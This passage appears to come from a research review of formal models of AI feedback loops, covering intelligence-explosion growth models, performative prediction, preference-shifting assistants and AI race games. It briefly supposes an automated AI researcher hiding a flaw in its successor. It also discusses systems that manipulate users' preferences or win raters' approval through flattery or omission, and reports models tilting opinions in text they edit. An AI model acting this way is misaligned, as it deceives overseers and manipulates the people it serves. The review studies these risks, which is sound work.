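The rate of software progress is disputed. Tadepalli uses four sources, with estimates from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists an estimate of 10-fold a year for all stages of development combined, taken from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, as staff numbers have, these rates imply values of *r* from 0.1 to 2.6.

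The lowest figure comes from an experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained old kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and noise alone does not explain it. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any size contributed only about 2.6. If this is a fact about algorithms, software progress could slow sharply once computing power stopped growing, however many AI researchers worked on it. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies had little reason to look for improvements that work without more chips, because they expected to have more every year. In that case, the record of the past decade is weak evidence of what AI researchers could find with a fixed stock of chips.

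### The dispute over compute for experiments

AI researchers do most of their experiments by training models, and this takes chips. If AI systems supply a million times as much thinking but the number of chips stays the same, does research go a million times faster? The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for combining experiment compute *K* and labour *L* into effective research effort *F* is

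*F* = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.) In the table, *K* and *L* both start at 1, and only *L* increases.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no limit |

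When σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually sets a ceiling. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, *r* still has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* times labour's share of the research input has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, *b* has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Growth would then speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

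For the middle case, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two thirds of the research input at AI companies and labour the other third. This lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates are also below 1.

To measure σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded when compute became cheaper relative to people. They used data on wages, staff, computing prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and labour very good substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which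 labour cannot replace experiments at all.

A hypothetical company shows how the same purchases can support both results. Over a few years, the price of compute relative to wages halves, and the company's research compute per employee grows eightfold. Compute per employee has doubled three times while its relative price has halved once, so σ is 3. The company's largest model also grows eightfold over those years. An experiment on the largest model now takes eight times as much compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, so σ for these experiments is 0.

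The disagreement is about what researchers need in order to learn something, so more data of the same kind would not settle it. If a test on a model a thousandth of the size reliably shows what will work on the largest one, raw compute is the right input and a software explosion is much more likely. If ideas often fail when companies scale them up, near-frontier experiments are the right input. AI systems that do research might also become better than people at learning from small tests, which would reduce the need for large experiments over time. Whitfill and Wu's estimate does not include that possibility.

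No good record existed of how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. In their estimate for frontier experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

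Some historical evidence points against a very low σ for raw compute. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without the extra compute becoming useless, which is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.5. This evidence is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute.

AI research may accelerate greatly even with a compute bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83). Unlimited superintelligent labour would then make software progress about 30 times faster. A year's worth of progress would take about 12 days, though this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense.

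### When AI does only part of the research

In the basic equation, AI takes over all research at once. In practice, AI systems take over some tasks before others, and a thousand copies of a weak model may still be unable to do what one good researcher does. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) writes that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks.

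*GATE* follows this approach, splitting software and hardware research into many tasks and automating more of them as effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency) rises. The share of tasks automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers determine the research input. A growth equation like the one above converts this input into better software. Epoch AI set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, so unfinished tasks limit how much progress on the others can help.

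The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, defines research effort differently in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so progress can accelerate even if the number of experiments does not. If taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute, acceleration through taste alone requires *m* > *b*. (This is the condition *r* > 1 again, with *m* in place of λ.) With one developer's choice of parameters, 38% of simulations meet this condition. Many of the others still reach superintelligence quickly, and the median run takes about five years to go from an AI system that fully automates coding to superintelligence.

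The model has 33 parameters, so it is hard to tell by inspection whether the result depends on superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with only eight parameters that leaves out superhuman taste and full automation of coding. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, this model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The agreement between the two models is mildly reassuring, but both depend on present trends continuing, and in particular on companies adding more chips.

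Tadepalli keeps chips and staff fixed and asks how quickly the automated share has to grow. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and has unlimited capacity for them. People still have to do the rest, so research can be at most

1 / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

times what the people could do alone. Here σ is the elasticity between different research tasks, which is not the quantity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. With σ = 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase in research, and automating 90% allows about 370-fold. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the limits would be 2 and 10.

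AI systems therefore have to take on new tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling, and become cheaper to run fast enough to supply the labour needed to approach it. Neither can make up for the other, because cheaper AI still has to wait for people to do the tasks it hasn't learned, while AI that learns new tasks without getting cheaper has to spread the same workforce over more work.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share that is automated from time horizons, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes with 50% success. METR found that these have doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks are distributed as METR's test tasks suggest, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend due to increased training compute, Tadepalli estimates returns of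 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 (the figure in the earlier table) for lowering running costs. Both have to exceed 1 and the second is only just above it, so running costs are the likely bottleneck.

With all the uncertainties included, 49% of 200,000 simulated draws meet both conditions. Tadepalli cautions that this is not a 49% probability, because the underlying distributions are rough and span disagreements in the literature. The more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

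The model leaves out compute for experiments, so someone who expects that compute to limit progress should think an explosion less likely than these draws suggest. It also counts AI with better research taste than any human only as a cheaper way of doing a task, so someone who takes the AI Futures Project's mechanism seriously might think an explosion more likely.

### Adding chips and money

Keeping the number of chips fixed isolates the software loop, but AI can also help design chips and pay for factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on judgement rather than a fitted model, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition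 under which loops that reinforce one another produce explosive growth. Several loops can meet it together even if each is too weak alone. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

The hardware loops have longer delays, however, because a chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can copy better software to all its machines at once. The hardware loops may be more likely to sustain growth in the long run but contribute little in the first year or two.

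### A test against the present

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI has taken over research, and ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable
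- the response of capability to software efficiency, about 6.5 if capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by about 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

The middle number is the one with almost no evidence. As a rough upper figure, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026, though they think it is very likely too high. This works out to 9% for each of the 16 points gained since February 2025. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop amplifies progress but doesn't sustain an acceleration.

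An average over 16 points could hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would average 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, so their result is only weak evidence about next year and a reason to keep measuring.

They also separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. It could therefore accelerate in areas where a program can check the answer, such as making training code faster, while other abilities lag, including the ability to judge what a system is trying to do.

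### How much time people have to correct mistakes

None of these equations has a term for AI systems' goals. A system that hides a flaw in its successor counts towards *L* just as an honest one does, if its work makes the software more efficient. The growth models therefore can't predict whether automated researchers will be trustworthy. They are more useful for estimating how far AI will have advanced by the time people have understood a fault.

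Suppose an investigation takes a team six months. In the example with *r* = 1.2, efficiency goes through about half a doubling during the first investigation, about two doublings during one that starts after 12 doublings, and five during one that starts after 18. With *r* = 0.8, efficiency goes through only a sixteenth of a doubling during an investigation that starts after 12 doublings.

But an *r* below 1 does not guarantee a slow start. If *r* is 0.8 and automation makes research ten times faster overnight, so that the next doubling of efficiency takes a tenth of a year, efficiency doubles about six times in the first year. The pace takes nearly five years to fall back to one doubling a year, and by then efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. People responsible for safety should care at least as much about the size of the initial speed-up as about whether *r* is above or below 1. Much of the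 literature concentrates on that threshold, which mainly affects the long run.

Researchers would need similar estimates for safety research to learn whether the safety-research loop could keep up. They have no agreed measure of safety research output, so they do not yet have an *r* to compare.

Tadepalli concludes that in this model a regulator could prevent a software explosion by capping efficiency progress, even if AI kept learning new tasks. Reducing the returns by about 6% would be enough at the central estimate, but about 60% would be needed at the top of the estimated range. The regulator would also have to measure efficiency progress inside the companies, and published estimates of that progress currently differ by a factor of more than ten.

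## Models of AI systems that change the people and data they learn from

The growth models include people only as research workers. Other models cover the user loop and the training-data loop, in which an AI system changes the people and data that its developers later learn from. These models are far simpler than a real chatbot and its users, but they can show where repeated retraining leads and whether that outcome is desirable.

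### Retraining on a world the last model changed

A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Visitors then watch those videos for longer, partly because of the prediction. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues gave this kind of feedback a general mathematical form and named it performative prediction.

Suppose a platform predicts a video's average watch time, and the actual average is 10 minutes plus 0.5 times the prediction. The platform starts by predicting 0, and people watch for 10 minutes. It retrains and predicts 10, so they watch for 15. The next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A prediction of 20 is a performatively stable point, meaning that retraining on the data it produces gives the same prediction again.

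Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the general version:

outcome = *s* + *β* × prediction

Here *s* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that the prediction doesn't affect (perhaps the video's quality), and *β* is the strength of the feedback, or the loop gain. The stable point is *s*/(1 − *β*), the same formula as for the extra cars. Retraining converges if *β* is between −1 and 1. With *β* = 1.2, the predictions go 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing. A negative *β* describes self-defeating predictions, as when a traffic app sends so many drivers down an empty road that it jams. If *β* is below −1, the predictions swing more and more widely, like Wiener's rudder.

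Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition that covers many more kinds of model. Retraining converges if

*ε* × *B* / *γ* < 1

where *ε* is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, *B* limits how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the training error, and *γ* is the least curvature of that error, meaning how sharply it rises away from the best fit. In the video example with squared error, *B* and *γ* are equal and *ε* is 0.5, so the condition holds.

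A stable point may not be the best point, which this literature defines as the one with the smallest error after people have reacted. Suppose that promoting a video also makes watch times more varied, so that their variance is twice the prediction *p*. The expected squared error is then (10 − 0.5*p*)² + 2*p*, which is 40 at the stable point of 20 but reaches its minimum of 36 at a prediction of 16. At 16, the platform's predictions are two minutes too low on average, but watch times vary less. Retraining does not find this point because each round treats the current audience as fixed. If the platform started at 16, it would move to 18 and then closer to 20.

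Neither point is necessarily good for viewers. Half of the 20 minutes exist only because the platform predicted them.

Hardt's main result is that developers can stabilize even very strong feedback with a penalty on large predictions, which divides each new prediction by 1 + *δ*. With *β* = 1.5, ordinary retraining makes predictions grow without limit. With *δ* = 3, the prediction for a video with a stable signal of 10 settles at 4, although people watch it for 16 minutes, and the prediction for a video with a signal of 20 settles at 8. Both predictions are much too low, but the better video still ranks first, which may be all the platform needs.

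This works reliably only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose one video has a signal of 12 and a *β* of 0.2, and another has a signal of 10 and a *β* of 0.5. Without a penalty, they settle at 15 and 20, so the platform promotes the worse video because its audience is easier to influence.

Developers can also misjudge their effect on people by studying only their existing users. In *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), the worst case is that existing users fulfil a model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

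### Which preferences count if a system can change them?

A developer who trains a chatbot on people's approval has a harder problem, because the chatbot can change what those people approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to this case. Normally one fixed reward function scores every action. In the paper's version, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change *θ*.

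Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his old self. Over three steps the scores add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the system would get by doing nothing. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would object to being converted, but once converted he would also object to the system stopping.

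Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count. Six of them give a good idea of the choice:

| Preferences that count | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: those he starts with | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Locks people in, even if they later change their minds |
| Current: those he has at each moment | Converts him, given three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
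| Later: those he ends with | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores every objection from before the change |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people develop in ways they otherwise wouldn't |
| Reflective: for example, those he would have after careful thought | Depends on what he would conclude | Somebody has to decide which preferences these are |
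| All those he could come to have, with a veto for each | Leaves him alone | May forbid almost everything useful |

The other two answers are to count only the next moment, or to count current preferences but forbid any change in how they develop.

A system that serves a person's earlier preferences can still change them along the way, even though it gets no direct reward for doing so. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it while he is miserable.

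Shortening the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. It would protect Bob, because the system needs three steps to benefit from converting him. But clickbait brings an immediate benefit and reduces users' trust in the platform only later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human ratings most resembles the "later" row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can then score well by persuading the rater, for example by using flattery or leaving out information. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are closer to the "current" row.

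The mathematics does not distinguish manipulation from education. Suppose Bob dreads his first run, scores it at −100, and then comes to love running. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would be glad that somebody got him started. Carroll and colleagues say the right answer may depend on facts their model leaves out. They also assume that the developer knows a person's possible preferences and how those preferences change, so the real problem is harder.

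Retraining may not help. Suppose the developer regularly asks Bob what he wants and trains the system to provide it. If Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, he stays that way, but if he starts out as a believer, he keeps asking for more. Both outcomes are stable, so convergence isn't evidence that the outcome is good.

### A model of assistants and social norms

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, go from one person to a population. They work at Google DeepMind, and their default simulation has 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a list of 60 numbers, *V*. The assistant keeps its own estimate of them, *M*, which it updates at a rate *λ*:

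*M*(*t*+1) = (1 − *λ*) *M*(*t*) + *λV*(*t*)

The person's values then change for several reasons at once:

*V*(*t*+1) = *V*(*t*) + *w*<sub>soc</sub>(*N* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*<sub>learn</sub>(*E* − *V*) + noise

The first pull is towards *N*, the average of the person's neighbours. The second is towards the assistant's estimate, and the third is towards *E*, the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant influences its user.

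Because *M* is an average of the past, the assistant slows people's adaptation when conditions change. If *E* moves at a steady speed, people's values lag behind it by (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*<sub>learn</sub>) steps. With the default values (*α* and *λ* both 0.1, *w*<sub>learn</sub> 0.05), this is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updates faster, with *λ* = 0.5, the lag falls to 24 steps.

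People also recover slowly after a sudden change in conditions. The equations imply that a person's remaining error eventually halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, every 30 with *α* = 0.1 and every 90 with *α* = 0.5. People keep using the assistant throughout, because in this model their trust depends on how well it matches them, not on how well either matches the world. Tomašev and colleagues call the result value lock-in, but it is a long delay, since they also prove that the model always settles if conditions stop changing.

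The delay can feed back on itself if institutions follow what people value. If institutions move towards people's average values as fast as people learn from conditions, then at the default settings, conditions change at one half of the pace set by outside forces when nobody has an assistant and one third when everyone does.

The assistant in the model can only pull people towards their own past, so the finding that less influence is always better follows almost directly from the set-up. A real assistant might tell its user about a new law or a changed job market, which would raise *w*<sub>learn</sub>. The model also assumes that moving towards *E* is good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that if a society were drifting towards abandoning human rights, a lag would protect people.

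**One set of principles for everyone.** In an extension of the model, the developer also trains every assistant towards a fixed list of written values, *C*, with weight *w*<sub>const</sub>. This stands for documents such as Claude's constitution. Each assistant settles on a mixture of its user's values and the developer's, and pulls the user towards *C* with strength

*α*<sub>const</sub> = *α* × *w*<sub>const</sub> / (*λ* + *w*<sub>const</sub>)

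Take two communities whose circumstances favour values of +1 and −1 on some scale, and a developer whose principles sit at 0. The communities settle at plus and minus

*w*<sub>learn</sub> / (*w*<sub>learn</sub> + *α*<sub>const</sub> + 2*w*<sub>soc</sub>)

The table uses the default values and sets *w*<sub>const</sub> to 0.1, which makes *α*<sub>const</sub> 0.05.

| | Where the communities settle | Variance |
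|---|---|---|
| No contact, no written principles | +1 and −1 | 1 |
| Written principles only | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Contact only | +0.33 and −0.33 | 0.11 |
| Both | +0.25 and −0.25 | 0.06 |

The principles remove three quarters of the variance between communities that never meet. Ordinary contact removes even more at these settings, so the principles add less where people talk to one another. The pull can never exceed *α*, however strongly the developer trains in the principles, so the result depends mostly on how much assistants influence people.

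Moving *C* changes how far each community moves, but not how much variety is lost. If the developer's principles are at +1 and the communities have no contact, the first community stays at +1 and the second moves from −1 to 0. They end up one unit apart, just as they do when the principles are neutral and both communities move.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe a case in which nobody writes any principles and the users never meet. The assistants' estimates still converge if the assistants train on one another's output faster than they learn from their users. The training-data loop would then make people more alike through the user loop.

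### Alignment as control of changing preferences

Tomašev and colleagues simulate one remedy, an assistant that reduces its influence and updates faster when its user's values are far from *E*. This works in the simulation, where the program knows *E*. A real developer would need some way to measure how far a person's values are from the ones that suit the times. Somebody would then have to decide what those values are, which is also the problem in the "reflective" row of Carroll's table.

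Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and make people's changing preferences part of what the developer has to control. Their starting equation is

(*x*, *θ*, *b*)<sub>*t*+1</sub> ~ *P*( · | *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *b*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *m*<sub>*t*</sub>)

It says that the state of the world *x*, a person's preferences *θ* and their beliefs *b* all change together, with probabilities that depend on what the system does (*a*) and how it presents things (*m*). Preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The system should improve the person's well-being within five limits:

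- It must not cause too much conflict between the layers, such as between a want and a lasting commitment.
- The person must not strongly regret the result when they look back on it.
- The total change in their preferences, and its speed, must stay below set limits compared with a baseline.
- It must not add to factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences.
- The less certain it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

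Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule that gives every possible self a veto, because doing nothing always satisfies it and often little else would. Their own limits can distinguish between cases with identical scores. Bob the runner passes both the second and fourth limits. The converted Bob passes the second because he has no regrets, but he fails the fourth if the conspiracy theories are false.

The hard cases are changes that involve no factual error. Suppose someone becomes less ambitious after a year with an easy-going assistant and is content with that. Only the limit on total influence could rule this out, and somebody has to choose the limit and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they leave the values of both the limit and the baseline open.

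The choice of baseline matters even more across generations of models. If a developer measures how far each new model moves people from where they were at its release, ten successive models could each stay within the limit but together move people ten times as far as it allows. A limit meant to control the user loop therefore needs a baseline that does not reset with each release.

### Are values points in a space?

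One objection to the social-norms model is that values are not lists of numbers. If one community rests on Saturday and another on Sunday, they can't settle on a day halfway between. People also hold values for reasons, and a good argument can change several values at once or none.

Tomašev and colleagues largely accept this. They list the number lists and the simple pulls among their deliberate simplifications, and note that real people sometimes polarise or react against attempts to influence them. They argue that such models need few resources, so researchers can use them to find out which features matter and in which direction, then test those cases in simulations with language models, and finally study real people. They say that simulations cannot replace studies of real people. Kanwal and Tran avoid the objection by leaving the form of *θ* open, so that it could be a ranking or a set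 of probabilities, but their framework therefore predicts very little until somebody fills in the details.

The defence works better for some results than for others. An assistant with an outdated picture of its user would probably hold that person back under many ways of modelling values. The predicted loss of variety is less secure because it depends on how people influence one another. If the model is changed so that people ignore anyone whose values differ too much from their own, separate clusters can survive.

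### What anyone has measured

In principle, a platform can calculate *β* from three successive predictions, because each change is *β* times the one before. In the first example the predictions rise by 10 and then by 5, so *β* is 0.5. But suppose the stable signal rises from 10 to 12 before the second retraining. The predictions are now 0, 10 and 17, so the platform calculates *β* as 0.7 and expects its predictions to settle at 33. The true stable point is 24. Hardt shows that this method fails in general when conditions drift, as they usually do outside a model.

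Researchers have had more success measuring single links. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, discuss performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer its users. *Performative Power* (2022) estimates it for search advertising using earlier work by Narayanan and Kalyanam. An ad in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than in the second slot, an increase of about 21%. This is the effect of one display decision. Calculating the gain of the whole loop would also require measuring how much the extra clicks change the next model's ranking.

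For language models, the best measurement comes from having them edit people's writing. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models edit posts and arguments on 13 contested topics while preserving the meaning, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after. The models shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies mostly shifted them the same way. Asking the models for their opinions would not have revealed all of this, because they gave favourable answers about atheism but still shifted posts against it.

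Tsirtsis and colleagues model these shifts in a social network where people average their original opinion with the edited opinions of their neighbours. In an invented example, everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their original opinion a weight of 20%, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 1. One edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.55, but the population settles at about 0.64, because people react to edited posts and the AI system then edits their reactions too. Other researchers have tested the network model on people, but those tests didn't include an AI system.

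Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts. Grok's context agreed with posts against abortion rights more often than with posts for them, and the researchers traced the difference to a single written guideline in X's instructions. This supports the social-norms model's assumption that one line from a developer can bias what a system tells many people at once. The audit did not test whether the context changed readers' minds.

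No one has measured the most important number in the social-norms model, *α*, the rate at which an assistant pulls people back towards their own past values. Experiments have shown that AI systems can change people's beliefs, but mostly by arguing for a particular position, which is a different effect. The model's steps also have no fixed length, so an *α* of 0.1 would be an enormous influence if a step were a day and a modest one if it were a year.

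An experiment could measure it more directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to use either an assistant that remembers everything they have told it or the same assistant with a memory that fades after a month, then follow both groups through a large change such as a new job or the birth of a child. If the first group's priorities changed more slowly, researchers could use the difference to estimate *α* in real units of time.

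## Models of competition, regulation and institutions

The models of assistants and their users leave out rival developers, but a model of the competition loop needs at least two developers, because how careful a company is depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. In game-theoretic models, each player chooses what is best for itself given the others' choices. In evolutionary games, players copy whoever is doing well. System dynamics models usually track stocks and flows instead of individual players. The models' results differ on basic points, such as whether an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous, often because of one or two assumptions.

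### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

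Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

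*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this value exceeds 1, teams take full precautions. Teams are less cautious when there are more of them or when there is more enmity between them. They are more cautious when *µ* is larger, because ability then decides the race and they gain little by cutting corners.

The table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* = 2, so teams can differ in ability by up to twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

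| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. When all teams have full information, the leader's level of precaution is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a precaution level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

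Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When *µ* is 10, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk is 0.75% with two teams and 0.04% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model depends on there being one winner. Only that team's precautions affect the outcome, so a careless team that finishes second does no harm. If several companies release systems of similar strength, the risk may depend most on the least careful one.

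### Whether more competitors add danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) builds a model on that alternative assumption. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. A catastrophe follows if anyone passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so the loosest player sets the risk for everyone. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up equally loose, and the one who most wants to win determines which levels of looseness can be sustained.

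A common level of looseness *x* can last only if loosening by a further 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least this many percent:

*α* × (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*)

*N* is the number of players, and *α* is how decisive a technical advantage is. *π* is the value of winning divided by the harm of a catastrophe, both compared with losing safely. A higher result means players accept more danger before they stop loosening. With *α* = 1 and *π* = 0.1, the result is 0.024 for two players, 0.016 for five and 0.009 for ten. Players accept less danger when they have more rivals because loosening a little more then rarely changes who wins.

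But the formula gives a different answer when *π* is above 1, meaning that players want victory more than they fear catastrophe. With *π* = 3, a third player raises the result from 0.30 to 0.33. So two players are the worst case only if they fear catastrophe enough. Yet no matter how small *π* is, a large enough *α* makes every player drop all restrictions.

### Racing towards an expected loss

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached a different conclusion about the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

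The model also has a critical market size. Firms can expect to gain from AGI below that size, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

A made-up example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. A firm's yearly chance of reaching AGI is proportional to what it spends on speed. If it succeeds, the chance of catastrophe equals the share of its resources that went to speed. Reaching AGI safely is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, a catastrophe is worth −1 to every firm, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI with its initial resources, and one year with ten times as much.

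| Firms | Average value of AGI to each firm, at first | Risk of catastrophe, at first | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.15 | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | −0.16 | 28.1% | 29.2% |

The critical size here is three firms. In every row, firms want to beat their rivals, but they also care when the race ends. With two firms, both expect to gain from AGI, so impatience makes them hurry more. If they have ten times the resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so impatience matters less and they can devote a larger share to safety. With six firms, all expect to lose, so each has a reason to delay the end of the race, which makes them slightly more careful. If they have ten times the resources, no firm can delay the end by much, so they become less careful.

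None of the six firms wants to leave the race. A firm that left would still face the 28% risk of catastrophe but have no chance of the prize, so its expected utility would fall from −0.16 to −0.28.

A limit on computing power could therefore make a race safer if it has many competitors but more dangerous if it has few. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris (2026) that policies could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In the model, a company also has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to cut safety. If one company can credibly promise to go slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may benefit.

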